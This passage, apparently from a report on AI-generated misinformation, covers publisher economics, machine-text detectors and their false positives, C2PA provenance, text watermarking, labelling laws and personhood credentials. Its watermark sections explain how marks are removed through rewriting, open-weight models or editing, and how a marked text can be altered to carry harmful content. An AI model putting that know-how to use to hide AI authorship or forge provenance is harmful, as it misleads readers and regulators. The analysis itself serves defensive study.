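Fakes may also make a trusted source more valuable. Campante, Durante, Hagemeister and Sen (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German newspaper. They randomly assigned some readers to a survey that showed how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, then tracked readers' activity on the newspaper's site.

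The exercise raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered their trust in news, including Süddeutsche Zeitung itself, by 0.1 standard deviations. Yet daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5 percent immediately afterwards. Five months later, 1.1 percent more subscribers had stayed. This cut cancellations by about a third, because only about 3 in 100 subscribers would otherwise have left.

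Readers can trust a newspaper less than before and still find it more useful if their trust in the alternatives has fallen further. In the lemons model, this is like buyers paying more to a seller whose name they know.

The result probably applies best to established newspapers with loyal readers. Everyone in the experiment already read Süddeutsche Zeitung, and a careful new website would face the extra distrust without that loyalty. The exercise also used pictures, so the effect may differ for other kinds of fakes. It warned people only once, whereas readers who see fakes every day may get used to them or give up on news. The experiment shows how awareness of fakes affects demand for a trusted source, but it doesn't test what happens when people read an AI summary of that source's work instead of visiting its site.

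### Why free use and private deals can both underpay

If AI companies can use articles without paying, publishers bear the cost of finding things out while others collect some of the income. In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) argue that the obvious remedy, letting publishers refuse use of their articles or negotiate a price, would also pay them too little, even if negotiating costs nothing.

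The first reason is the buyer's market power. Suppose only one AI company buys articles, and each unit of quality is worth 10 to it. An article of quality q costs its writer q²/2 to produce. The best quality is 10, where one more unit costs exactly what it is worth. At a price of p per unit, the writer produces quality p, and the company's profit is

(10 − p)p.

This is largest at a price of 5, so the writer produces half the best quality. The company would get better articles by paying more, but it would also have to pay more for every unit it already buys.

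The second reason is that articles overlap. Training an AI model on one typical article teaches it something about thousands of similar ones. AI companies therefore prefer representative material, and in Dai and colleagues' theoretical model they underpay the most original writers by the largest margin, which the paper calls the "originality penalty". The penalty fits training data better than search, where the only report of last night's council meeting may be very valuable to an answer engine asked what happened there.

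Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that negotiates for all creators together and divides the payment according to what each contributes. Bargaining collectively offsets the buyer's power, and dividing the payment this way rewards originality. But they assume the intermediary knows how much effort and originality went into each work. That would be hard to judge for millions of articles, especially if publishers can use AI to make a copied story look new.

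An AI company has some reason to leave its sources enough revenue to keep producing. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Content Creation, and Platforms*, by Katsamakas and Sanchez-Cartas, models a platform whose summaries capture part of creators' revenue. Creators leave if they can no longer cover their costs. The platform never does best by taking all the revenue, because it needs the creators' content, but it still takes enough to reduce the number of creators and leave consumers of content worse off. Small changes to the model can reverse some of these effects.

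### What AI companies have paid so far

The best-known licensing deals are with large companies, which have much more bargaining power than a small local newspaper. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year, and OpenAI's agreement with News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Amazon reportedly pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, enough to fund about a hundred investigations like the one into North Carolina's probation system.

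Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The judge had ruled that training on books the company bought was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that downloading pirated copies was not. The settlement therefore compensates authors for the pirated downloads and gives them no continuing income from Anthropic's models.

Under other proposals, AI companies would pay for each use. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, launched a system that let sites charge AI companies for each page their crawlers fetched. It has since switched to paying publishers per citation, PPC Land reports. An AI company can fetch an article once and use it in many answers, so payment per citation should match the article's value more closely. But it would also reward publishers of the AI-generated pages that chatbots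 already cite.

Britain's competition authority has proposed letting publishers keep their work out of Google's summaries. Agarwal and Sen doubt that this would restore much traffic, because Google can still show a summary drawn from other sites. According to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), Google has begun its own licensing pilots and payment tests.

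Governments could also require payment. Under Canada's Online News Act, which covers links to news rather than AI answers, Google agreed to pay publishers 100 million Canadian dollars a year, while Meta avoided paying by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram. In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence that would let AI companies train on any lawfully accessed work in return for royalties. A compulsory scheme could reach small publishers that nobody negotiates with, but it would need a rule for who qualifies. If it paid by the page, the owner of the 18 machine-written sites with 290,000 posts could claim more than most newspapers.

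## Can detectors filter out machine-written text?

The best commercial detectors now make very few mistakes on whole articles, though cheaper ones can fail completely on text from new language models. But a detector only estimates whether a machine wrote a page, which is weak evidence of whether the page is true. A search engine that demoted every machine-written page would demote many accurate pages while leaving false pages written by people in place.

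### How detectors work

One kind of detector measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, define the text's entropy as

H = −(1/N) Σ log P(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁),

where d₁ to d_N are its tokens. Perplexity is e to the power H. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Language models mostly pick likely tokens, so their writing tends to have low perplexity.

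Detectors can also mistake predictable human writing for machine-written text. He and Govindan used a detector called Binoculars, which compares a text's perplexity with how surprising one model's predictions are to another. Their system classified a site that hosts the Bible as machine-written, because the Bible appears so often in training data that language models can predict it.

The other main kind of detector is a classifier that learns from labelled examples of human and machine writing. Pangram, a company that sells one, generates AI counterparts to human texts to train it. The company also adjusts the detector to be five times less likely to flag a human text than to miss an AI one.

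A classifier can learn to rely on quirks of its training texts that don't show whether a machine wrote them. Al Ali and colleagues trained one on Czech newspapers, magazines and books. It was 99 percent accurate on similar texts but flagged 66 percent of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT as machine-written. On schoolchildren's essays, its accuracy fell from 72 to 42 percent when the researchers replaced an unusual space character with ordinary spaces.

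A third method, asking a general-purpose language model who wrote the text, has recently caught up. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram's detector caught the same share and flagged no human ones. (One of the researchers works for Pangram.) A language model can also quote the passages behind its verdict, which gives an accused writer something to dispute. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that ordinary detectors cannot cite evidence for a flag.

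### Why a 1 percent error rate can be too high

Suppose 50 of 1,000 websites are machine-written, and a detector catches all 50 but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 9 or 10 human sites, so about one flagged site in six is human-made. He and Govindan use this example to explain why a web filter needs a very low false positive rate. If p is the machine-written share and f is the false positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong is

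f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + p].

A detector may also have a much higher error rate on real web pages than in a laboratory test. Visokay and colleagues set a free version of Pangram's detector to flag 1 percent of the human texts in a test collection. Among web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 percent of those written only in English and 28.5 percent of those that mixed English with another language. The table shows what these rates would mean for a detector that catches all machine-written text.

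| False positive rate | Wrong flags if 5% of items are machine-written | Wrong flags if 20% are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 16% | 4% |
| 4.5% | 46% | 15% |
| 28.5% | 84% | 53% |

The same detector's flags are therefore less reliable where AI text is rare. A larger share of them will be wrong on government and university sites, where about 6 percent of pages contain AI text, than on commercial sites.

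### Judging fifteen pages together

By classifying whole sites instead of single pages, He and Govindan cut the false positive rate to 0.12 percent. They discarded pages that were short, consisted mostly of lists or largely repeated text from elsewhere on the site. Binoculars then scored 15 of each site's remaining pages, and a simple classifier labeled the site based on how those scores were spread. With only one page per site, the system wrongly flagged 0.70 percent of human-written sites and missed 15.2 percent of machine-written ones. Using 15 pages lowered the miss rate to 1.5 percent.

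Pooling pages cannot remove errors that affect a whole site. If a detector wrongly flagged 5 percent of human pages and the errors were independent, it would flag most of a site's 15 pages on fewer than one human site in five million. The actual rate in He and Govindan's study was about one in 800. Every page of the Bible site is scripture. Visokay and colleagues also found that false positives cluster within sites, probably because the pages share a template.

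The 0.12 percent figure also comes from sites archived in 2014, so the rate may differ for human sites today. Many sites are too small for this method. In Bing's results, He and Govindan found 59,046 sites, but they could collect 15 suitable pages from only 18,169.

### How detectors age

In April 2025, He and Govindan made 45 sites with an AI website builder from Wix, and their detection system missed only about 2 percent of them. Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026. The system caught none of the 67 sites they made with the new version, because the detector Binoculars scored the sites' text as human-like. The system also missed every site they generated with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, though it still caught most of those from some less advanced models.

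Pangram's commercial detector identified all 67 new sites, but He and Govindan estimate that checking 100,000 sites with it would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. Using GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, to check 15 pages on each site would cost about $40,000, based on Desai and colleagues' figure of $27 per thousand documents.

These are retail prices, and a search engine that built its own detector would probably pay much less. It could also limit the expensive check to pages about to appear near the top of its results, since the rest get little attention. But it would have to keep paying for updates. For example, the new version that Pangram (2026) released in May was better at detecting the latest language models.

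### Tests of commercial detectors

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including news articles, novels and reviews. The research group Epoch AI tested newer versions in June 2026 on 495 passages from before 2022. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram's detector on 20,100 old web pages.

| Human texts wrongly flagged | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
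|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, 1,992 texts | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI, 495 passages | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Visokay and colleagues, 20,100 pages | 0.01% | not tested | not tested |

The third test is the most useful for judging a web filter because it is the largest and used ordinary web pages. It found two errors, which is consistent with the 0.0041 percent error rate that Pangram's own researchers report in the *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026). In Epoch AI's test, all three detectors also caught at least 99 percent of AI text written from a simple prompt.

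These tests use old writing because nobody can be sure that a recent text is human. Detectors disagree more about recent writing. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that, of 500 newspaper articles that an earlier version of Pangram's detector had classed as AI-written, GPTZero classed 108 as human. Some of these articles may have been partly AI-written, which makes them hard to class as one or the other.

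Detectors make errors more often on very short texts, so they are less reliable on reviews, comments and social media posts than on articles. For restaurant reviews of fewer than 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false positive rates of 2.5 percent for Pangram and 3.3 percent for GPTZero. Originality.ai gave no score for some short texts.

### Writers using a second language

In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of English-test essays by Chinese students as machine-written, compared with 5 percent of essays by American eighth-graders. Al Ali and colleagues ran the same essays through a more recent commercial detector, Plagramme. It flagged 23 percent of the Chinese students' essays, which is still far too many, and none of the Americans'.

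Language learners have a smaller vocabulary, which makes their writing more predictable. This is the usual explanation for why detectors mistake it for machine-written text. Learners' grammatical mistakes make their writing less predictable, and Al Ali and colleagues found that this effect is stronger in Czech, which has complicated word endings. Learners' essays were less predictable (had higher entropy) than native speakers' essays, and none of the three detectors tested was consistently biased against learners.

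A larger study found no bias in English either. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much influence, and false flags were no more common for international applicants or people who had taken an English test. Those essays were 250 to 500 words long. The testing company Turnitin reported a gap between native and non-native writers only on texts under 300 words, so length may explain part of the difference between studies.

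Detectors vary widely in how often they wrongly flag human writing as machine-written. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. The false positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. When human editors polished the manuscripts, one detector's rate fell from 17 to 8 percent and another's rose from 25 to 32 percent. A website that installs a free detector without testing it on its own users' writing could exclude nearly all of those users.

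Translation can also cause false flags. Pangram acknowledges that one update slightly increased them for human writing that had been through Google Translate. A filter could therefore hide accurate pages written by people who rely on translation to reach English speakers.

### What should a filter look for?

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would be a poor filter for falsehood. Suppose that 20 of 100 pages about a medicine are machine-written, and that two of those 20 and four of the 80 human-written pages contain a serious error. Removing every machine-written page would eliminate two of the six inaccurate pages, along with 18 accurate ones. These numbers are invented, but the share of false claims in Dolezal and colleagues' small samples did not rise as AI text spread.

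Authorship matters when readers want to know what a person can do. In Isley and colleagues' study, AI improved the quality of application essays, but admissions staff gave lower scores to essays they thought AI had written. That may be reasonable for an essay meant to show the applicant's own ability. But someone looking up a dose needs the right number, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote the page.

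People and AI also often produce a text together. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a language model improve the prose of published abstracts. The detector Pangram flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015 but 64 percent of the improved versions, and GPTZero flagged 38 percent of them. The detectors correctly flagged wording that AI had changed, but the findings still came from the researchers. A filter that demoted these abstracts would penalize people who had done all the work of the research.

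Duplicate text is a safer target for filters, because readers lose little if a search engine hides the second copy of a page. But Google's Panda update showed that filtering duplicates can hurt honest shops that use a supplier's descriptions. It also doesn't remove false pages whose text is original.

A publisher's behaviour is harder to measure than its wording, but evidence from behaviour doesn't become obsolete when new language models appear. He and Govindan found that 17.3 percent of machine-written sites with a Google advertising account shared it with another site in their sample, about twice the rate among other sites. A shared account proves little by itself, since a newspaper group's sites might also share one. It becomes much stronger evidence when the sites also publish thousands of articles under an invented author. Email providers similarly learned to judge the machine that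 sent a message as well as the message itself.

### Automated fact-checking

Checking accuracy directly would be the best filter if it worked at scale. There is some reason for hope, because a language model rated nearly half a million claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion research, and its ratings mostly matched those of professional fact-checkers.

A checker with good average agreement is reliable enough to compare groups of conversations, but not to penalise individual pages. If it wrongly disputes 2 percent of true claims, an accurate article with 20 claims has a 33 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A search engine would do better to act only when the checker disputes several claims or a serious one, such as a dangerous dose.

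A checker also needs reliable sources to compare a claim with. It can easily correct the date of a war, but when the News and Observer first reported its count of killings by people on probation, no other source could have confirmed it. An automatic checker that treated unconfirmed claims as false would penalise original reporting, the most expensive kind of accurate content. It might also accept a false claim that many cheaply made pages repeat. Chatbots with web search already cite some AI-generated pages, so the reliability of the checker's sources also has to be verified.

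### When to demote a page

Jabarian and Imas suggest that a website choose the highest false positive rate it will accept and then adjust the detector to meet it. To choose that rate, the website has to weigh the harm of a mistake. If the harm of wrongly demoting a good page is nine times the benefit of demoting a bad one, demotion is worthwhile only when at least 90 percent of flagged pages deserve it.

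If 5 percent of sites are machine-written, the detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human sites fails this test because only 84 percent of its flags are correct. The pooled method from He and Govindan passes, with about 98 percent of its flags correct, but only if every machine-written site deserves demotion. If half of those sites are useful, even a perfect authorship detector would fail.

A search engine therefore has good grounds to demote a site when a tested detector flags many of its pages and there is other evidence of harm, such as invented authors or repeated factual errors. It should also let the owner appeal. A flag on a single page, a short text or a text that AI may only have edited should only prompt a human check.

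That check should focus on the claims and sources rather than on whether the text sounds like AI. Shown one AI-written and one human-written essay, the admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' study would have picked out the AI one only about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. If the question is who wrote the text, Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the writer's own explanation.

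In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing began reviewing its winning story days after giving the award, because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as machine-written. The author denies using AI. The flag was reason enough to ask questions, but it would not be enough to take the prize away.

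## Can provenance records and labels tell readers what to trust?

Provenance is a checkable record of who made an item, with what tools, and how it changed afterwards. The record comes from the person or software that produced the item, whereas a detector estimates where a text came from. Email has used the simplest kind of provenance for about two decades to prove which domain sent a message. This has made forged addresses easier to catch but hasn't made senders more honest.

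### What a verified email proves

Email's original design lets senders type any address they like in the "From" line, so a fraudster can pose as a bank. Three later additions help catch this. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain such as bank.example publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check. A message can pass both checks for a domain that the recipient never sees, so DMARC requires the verified domain to match the one in the "From" line. DMARC also lets the domain's owner ask other servers to junk or refuse messages that fail.

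According to EmailCloud's *2024*, a short history of the change, the industry treated authentication as optional for two decades. Mail providers could not refuse unverified mail because many honest senders had not set up the checks, and senders had little reason to set them up while providers accepted everything. A large company also had to track down every outside firm that sent newsletters or payslips in its name. The checks could also block legitimate mail, because a forwarded message arrives from a server not on the original domain's list. When Yahoo asked other providers in 2014 to refuse unverified mail from its addresses, it disrupted mailing lists that included Yahoo users.

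Google and Yahoo broke this deadlock in February 2024. Anyone who sends more than 5,000 emails a day to Gmail accounts now has to use SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC policy (Dyba, 2024, *Google and Yahoo's New Email Requirements and Recommendations*). Valimail, which sells authentication services, cites Google's results in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Google reported 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, and 265 billion fewer in 2024. If both figures describe the same drop, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived.

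These figures count unverified mail, which is different from spam. A fraudster who registers bank-security.example can pass all three checks, because the message did come from that domain. Google accepts a DMARC policy of "none", with which a domain's owner asks other servers to take no action against forgeries. But Gmail and Yahoo also require senders to keep their reported spam rate below 0.3 percent, according to OneSignal, which sends messages for businesses. Verification makes that rule much easier to enforce, because a spammer can't escape complaints by forging somebody else's domain.

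### A signed history for a photograph

The C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, applies digital signatures to images and other files. Users see the result as "Content Credentials".

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. The camera calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the image changes. It writes the hash into a record with the time and the camera model, then signs the record with a secret key. An editor later crops and brightens the picture. The editing software adds both changes to the record, calculates a new hash and signs again. When a reader opens the picture, viewing software checks the signatures, recalculates the hash and shows the record. If someone has since pasted a shark into the water without updating the record, the recalculated hash won't match the recorded one and the check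 will fail.

But the person who added the shark can delete the record, leaving a file with no record, like most others on the web. Social media platforms often do this by accident. SoftwareSeni's *Durable Content Credentials* explains that Facebook, Instagram, X and WhatsApp routinely strip all embedded data from uploads, while LinkedIn keeps the record and shows an icon that readers can click. One remedy is to add an invisible watermark to the image as well, as OpenAI does.

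A valid signature proves which key signed the file, so its reliability depends on the device that holds the key. The encyclopedia article *Content Credentials* reports that a flaw found in a Nikon camera in 2025 let people combine an inauthentic image with an authentic photo and still get a valid signature. Nikon revoked the certificates. Even a camera that works correctly will sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake image.

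Readers rarely have a provenance record to check. *C2PA content credentials*, from the IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, reports that 15 of 6,845 images checked in July 2026 had C2PA records, or 0.22 percent. The share had been 0.09 percent in May.

Platforms also ignore many of the records they receive. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. A March 2026 test by the publication Indicator found some improvement but large gaps. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* notes that Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI as AI-generated, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta, which owns Instagram, labels its images with a standard data field that the other platforms apparently did not read.

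### How a watermark hides in word choices

Signed records are less useful for text because copying a paragraph from a signed document doesn't copy the record. A text watermark survives copying because it is in the choice of words. Google DeepMind published a watermarking method called SynthID-Text in 2024, and Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of it.

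A language model completing "The weather today was cold and" might give "overcast" and "grey" the same probability, and would normally choose between them at random. A watermarking system uses a secret key and the last few words to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1, as unpredictably as a coin toss. In a simplified version of SynthID-Text, the model draws two candidates using its normal probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks either if they tie. The scores depend on the preceding words, so "grey" may score 1 in one sentence and 0 in the next, and the watermark favours neither word overall.

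Someone with the key can later recalculate the scores. In ordinary text, about half the words score 1. In watermarked text, the share is

1/2 + (1 − C)/4,

where C is the chance that the model draws the same word twice. With two equally likely words, C is 1/2 and the share is 62.5 percent. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" will do. C is then 1 and the share stays at half, so that word provides no evidence.

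To test a passage, the detector counts the words that score 1. An unmarked 200-word passage averages 100 of these, and a threshold of 117 wrongly flags about 1 percent of such passages. For the 50-word passage, the threshold is 34. The table shows how much marked text this test would catch.

| Marked passage | Average number of words scoring 1 | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words, each a choice between two equally likely words | 125 | 89% |
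| 50 such words | 31 | 26% |
| 200 words, but only 50 involve a choice | 106 | 7% |
| 200 words, after someone replaces 50 at random | 106 | 7% |

Editing does so much damage because each score depends on several words. If a score depends on a word and the four before it, replacing a quarter of the words leaves about 24 percent of the scores intact (0.75⁵). The real method compares many more candidates for each word, so the same passage provides more evidence, but the method has the same weaknesses.

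OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, also works much better on long, unedited passages. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's results at a target false positive rate of 1 percent. For text about psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95 percent of passages twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where writers have less choice of words. Detection fell to 17 percent after a quarter of the words changed.

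A watermark can survive more editing in a longer text, especially if the test for each word depends on fewer other words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* describes a method in which the preceding word determines which words the model should avoid. Changing 200 words in a 1,000-word text can break that rule at most 400 times, because each change affects only that word and the next. At least 600 words would still follow the rule. In text without a watermark, about 500 would follow it by chance, and 600 would be very unlikely.

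A mark that survives editing makes forgery easier. In a study for the European Commission, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, Puccetti (2026) points out that someone can edit a marked text to say something harmful and leave the AI company's mark in place. For example, adding "not" to a sentence about a medicine reverses the advice. A signed file record can't be forged in this way, but it is easy to remove. Puccetti concludes that no single method meets all the requirements of EU law.

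Some users also worry that watermarks make the writing worse. Anthropic says that its own tests found no effect, and that users of Google's Gemini rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. But *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) argues that nobody outside either company can currently verify these claims.

### Why cheap text can escape the mark

The owner of a content farm can avoid a watermark in several ways. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* announced the textGrain watermark in October 2026. The company planned to turn it on by default only for ChatGPT and Codex (its coding tool) in the EU. Businesses that use OpenAI's models through its programming interface have to turn it on themselves. Claude's watermark applies worldwide, but Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older models may not reliably mark text if a developer changes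 certain settings.

Anyone determined to avoid a watermark can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. They can remove any code that adds a watermark, and can also use the model to rewrite marked text from another company's model. The CopyCop network of fake news sites already runs its own models. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* therefore suggests the modest aim of identifying most of the text from popular models, while accepting that watermarking will be of limited use when the stakes are high.

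Ordinary readers can't check for these watermarks themselves, because OpenAI and Anthropic limit their text detectors mainly to approved organisations such as researchers and fact-checkers. OpenAI cites the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. That caution is reasonable, but it leaves most people dependent on others to check. Ball (2026) calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*.

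Even if all the detectors were public, a website would have to check each page against every company's watermark, because each company has its own key. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1 percent of human-written pages, and their errors are independent, at least one will flag nearly 10 percent of those pages. Puccetti proposes a central service that would send a text to each participating company. Each company's detector would need a much lower false positive rate for this to work.

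### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, and chatbots must identify themselves as AI. An amendment gave providers of systems already on the EU market until December 2 to start marking output. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for failing to mark output at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

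The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version of a voluntary code on June 10. Companies that sign can use its measures to show that they comply, while others have to convince regulators that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them.

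The duty to show readers a label is much narrower. It covers deepfakes and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission explains that the text doesn't need a label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* adds that the review has to be genuine and documented.

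This exception sensibly gives more weight to whether someone checked an article than to who wrote it, but a content farm can claim to have reviewed its articles, and a regulator would need to inspect its records to verify that. The farm's thousands of posts about eggs probably don't need a label anyway, since they hardly concern the public interest. A foreign propaganda site can ignore the rule for the same reasons that spammers ignored the CAN-SPAM Act.

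China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, put more responsibility on platforms. AI services have to add visible labels to much of the content they generate, including text, and a hidden label to the file's metadata. Platforms have to check for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell users that the item is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the platform finds other signs of AI, it has to mark the item as suspected AI content.

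California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but leaves out text, so it does little about cheaply produced articles. It applies to AI providers with more than a million monthly users, who must add hidden marks and offer a free tool to check for them. The state legislature delayed the start from January to August 2026.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules apply from | August 2026 | September 2025 | August 2026 |
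| AI companies must mark text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Readers must see a label on AI text | Only for unreviewed text on matters of public interest | In many cases | No |
| Platforms must look for marks | Not under Article 50 | Yes | From January 2027, but not for text |

California will require large platforms to show provenance data and forbid them to knowingly strip it. This may be the most useful measure for photographs, because it addresses the main reason readers seldom see C2PA records.

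### How readers respond to labels

Labelling a chatbot as AI does not seem to make it less persuasive. In an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a disclosure that included the EU's label for AI content. Nearly everyone shown the label (97.8 percent) remembered it afterwards. The experiment was large enough to rule out the label raising or lowering the chatbot's effect by more than 3.7 points. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its effect.

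This fits the finding that chatbots persuade mainly by making many factual claims. People who learn that they are talking to a machine still have all those claims to consider. They have a reason to look for what it left out if they learn that it is meant to persuade them.

Labels on text can change how accurate it seems without changing readers' opinions. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a representative sample of British adults read about a policy. Those who saw an AI label thought the text was less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but supported it about as much as everyone else. The effect on perceived accuracy was smaller among people the researchers had first reminded that AI is used in writing, so it may shrink as people get used to AI text.

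Labels can also make people doubt true content. Altay and Gilardi found in 2024 that American and British readers were slightly less likely to believe headlines labelled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. Labelling a headline false had about three times as large an effect.

Careful writers could face this penalty too. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release drafted by a person could carry an AI mark if Claude tidied or translated it. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words to detect. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a reporter's accurate investigation would be marked if Claude translated it into English. If platforms turned such marks into visible labels, some readers would trust the reporter less, while a propagandist could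 avoid the label by using an open-weight model.

Labelling some items may lead readers to trust unlabelled ones too much. In experiments published in 2020, Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines and found that people became more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. This "implied truth effect" disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, presumably because people no longer took a missing label as a sign of approval. Those warnings were about accuracy, so AI labels may have a weaker effect of this kind.

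Readers can infer very little from a missing AI label. Suppose AI wrote 24 of 100 pages and a third of those, or 8 pages, have labels. A reader who assumed that people wrote the 92 unlabeled pages would be wrong about 16 of them, or 17 percent.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Another approach is to verify the person behind an account instead of the text. A proof of personhood shows a website that an account belongs to a real person who has not already used the same proof to open another account there. This could make it much harder for one propagandist to pose as many people. But a verified person can still post an article written by a chatbot or write lies themselves.

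In a 2024 paper on "personhood credentials", Adler, Hitzig and colleagues describe how this could work without revealing anyone's name. A government office or company first checks that an applicant is a person and doesn't already have a credential from it. The credential is a secret stored on the person's phone. When the person joins a forum, the phone combines the secret with the forum's name to produce a code, along with a mathematical proof that the code comes from a valid credential. If the person tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same code and the forum rejects it. The phone produces a different code for each site, so two sites can't tell from the codes that they share a user.

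People could still sell or lend their credentials. A propagandist who wants a thousand accounts would have to find about a thousand people willing to help, which is possible but much harder than writing a program to register the accounts. Having several issuers would also weaken the limit, because one person could get a credential from each. A single issuer would avoid that problem but could shut someone out of much of the internet by refusing or cancelling their credential.

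The first check is also a privacy risk, because the issuer has to make sure that nobody applies twice. An issuer that relies on identity documents excludes people who have none. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises instead, but people can't change their irises if the data is stolen, as they could a password. Data protection authorities in Spain and Hong Kong ordered World to stop collecting scans in 2024.

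Good cryptography can hide the link between a credential and what its owner writes, but most people can't check that the software works as promised. If a forum asks for proof of personhood before accepting posts, a waterworks employee who wants to warn the town about contamination may decide that posting anonymously is no longer safe.

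## Can reputation systems reward accuracy?

A reputation system bases trust in a source on its past conduct or other people's ratings of it. A publisher that wants to keep readers' trust has a reason to check its facts, even when readers can't judge an article themselves. That reason disappears if the publisher gains more from cheating than it loses, or if it can escape a bad record by changing its name.

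### When honesty pays

In the lemons example, an accurate article costs 10 to produce and sells for 15 if readers trust it, while a cheap one costs 1 and sells for 3. A trusted publisher that passes off a cheap article as an accurate one saves 9. If readers find out, its later articles sell for only 3, and its profit on each drops from 5 to 2. Let G be the one-time gain from cheating, q the chance that readers find out, L the profit lost on each later article, and N the number of later articles the publisher expects to sell. Honesty pays if

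G < qNL.

If G is 9 and L is 3, and readers catch every cheat, accuracy is more profitable than cheating only for a publisher that expects more than three further sales. If readers catch one cheat in ten, the publisher has to expect more than 30. A daily newspaper easily meets both conditions, but a site that depends on one-time visits from search engines may meet neither.

Language models make the condition harder to meet. If a cheap article costs 0.01 instead of 1, cheating saves 9.99. A publisher caught cheating makes 2.99 on each later article, so L falls to 2.01. Even if readers always catch cheating, a publisher now needs about five later sales, instead of three, for accuracy to pay.

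### The price of a new name

The inequality assumes that a disgraced publisher has to keep its name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled what happens when a new name is free. Players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can look up the record attached to a name.

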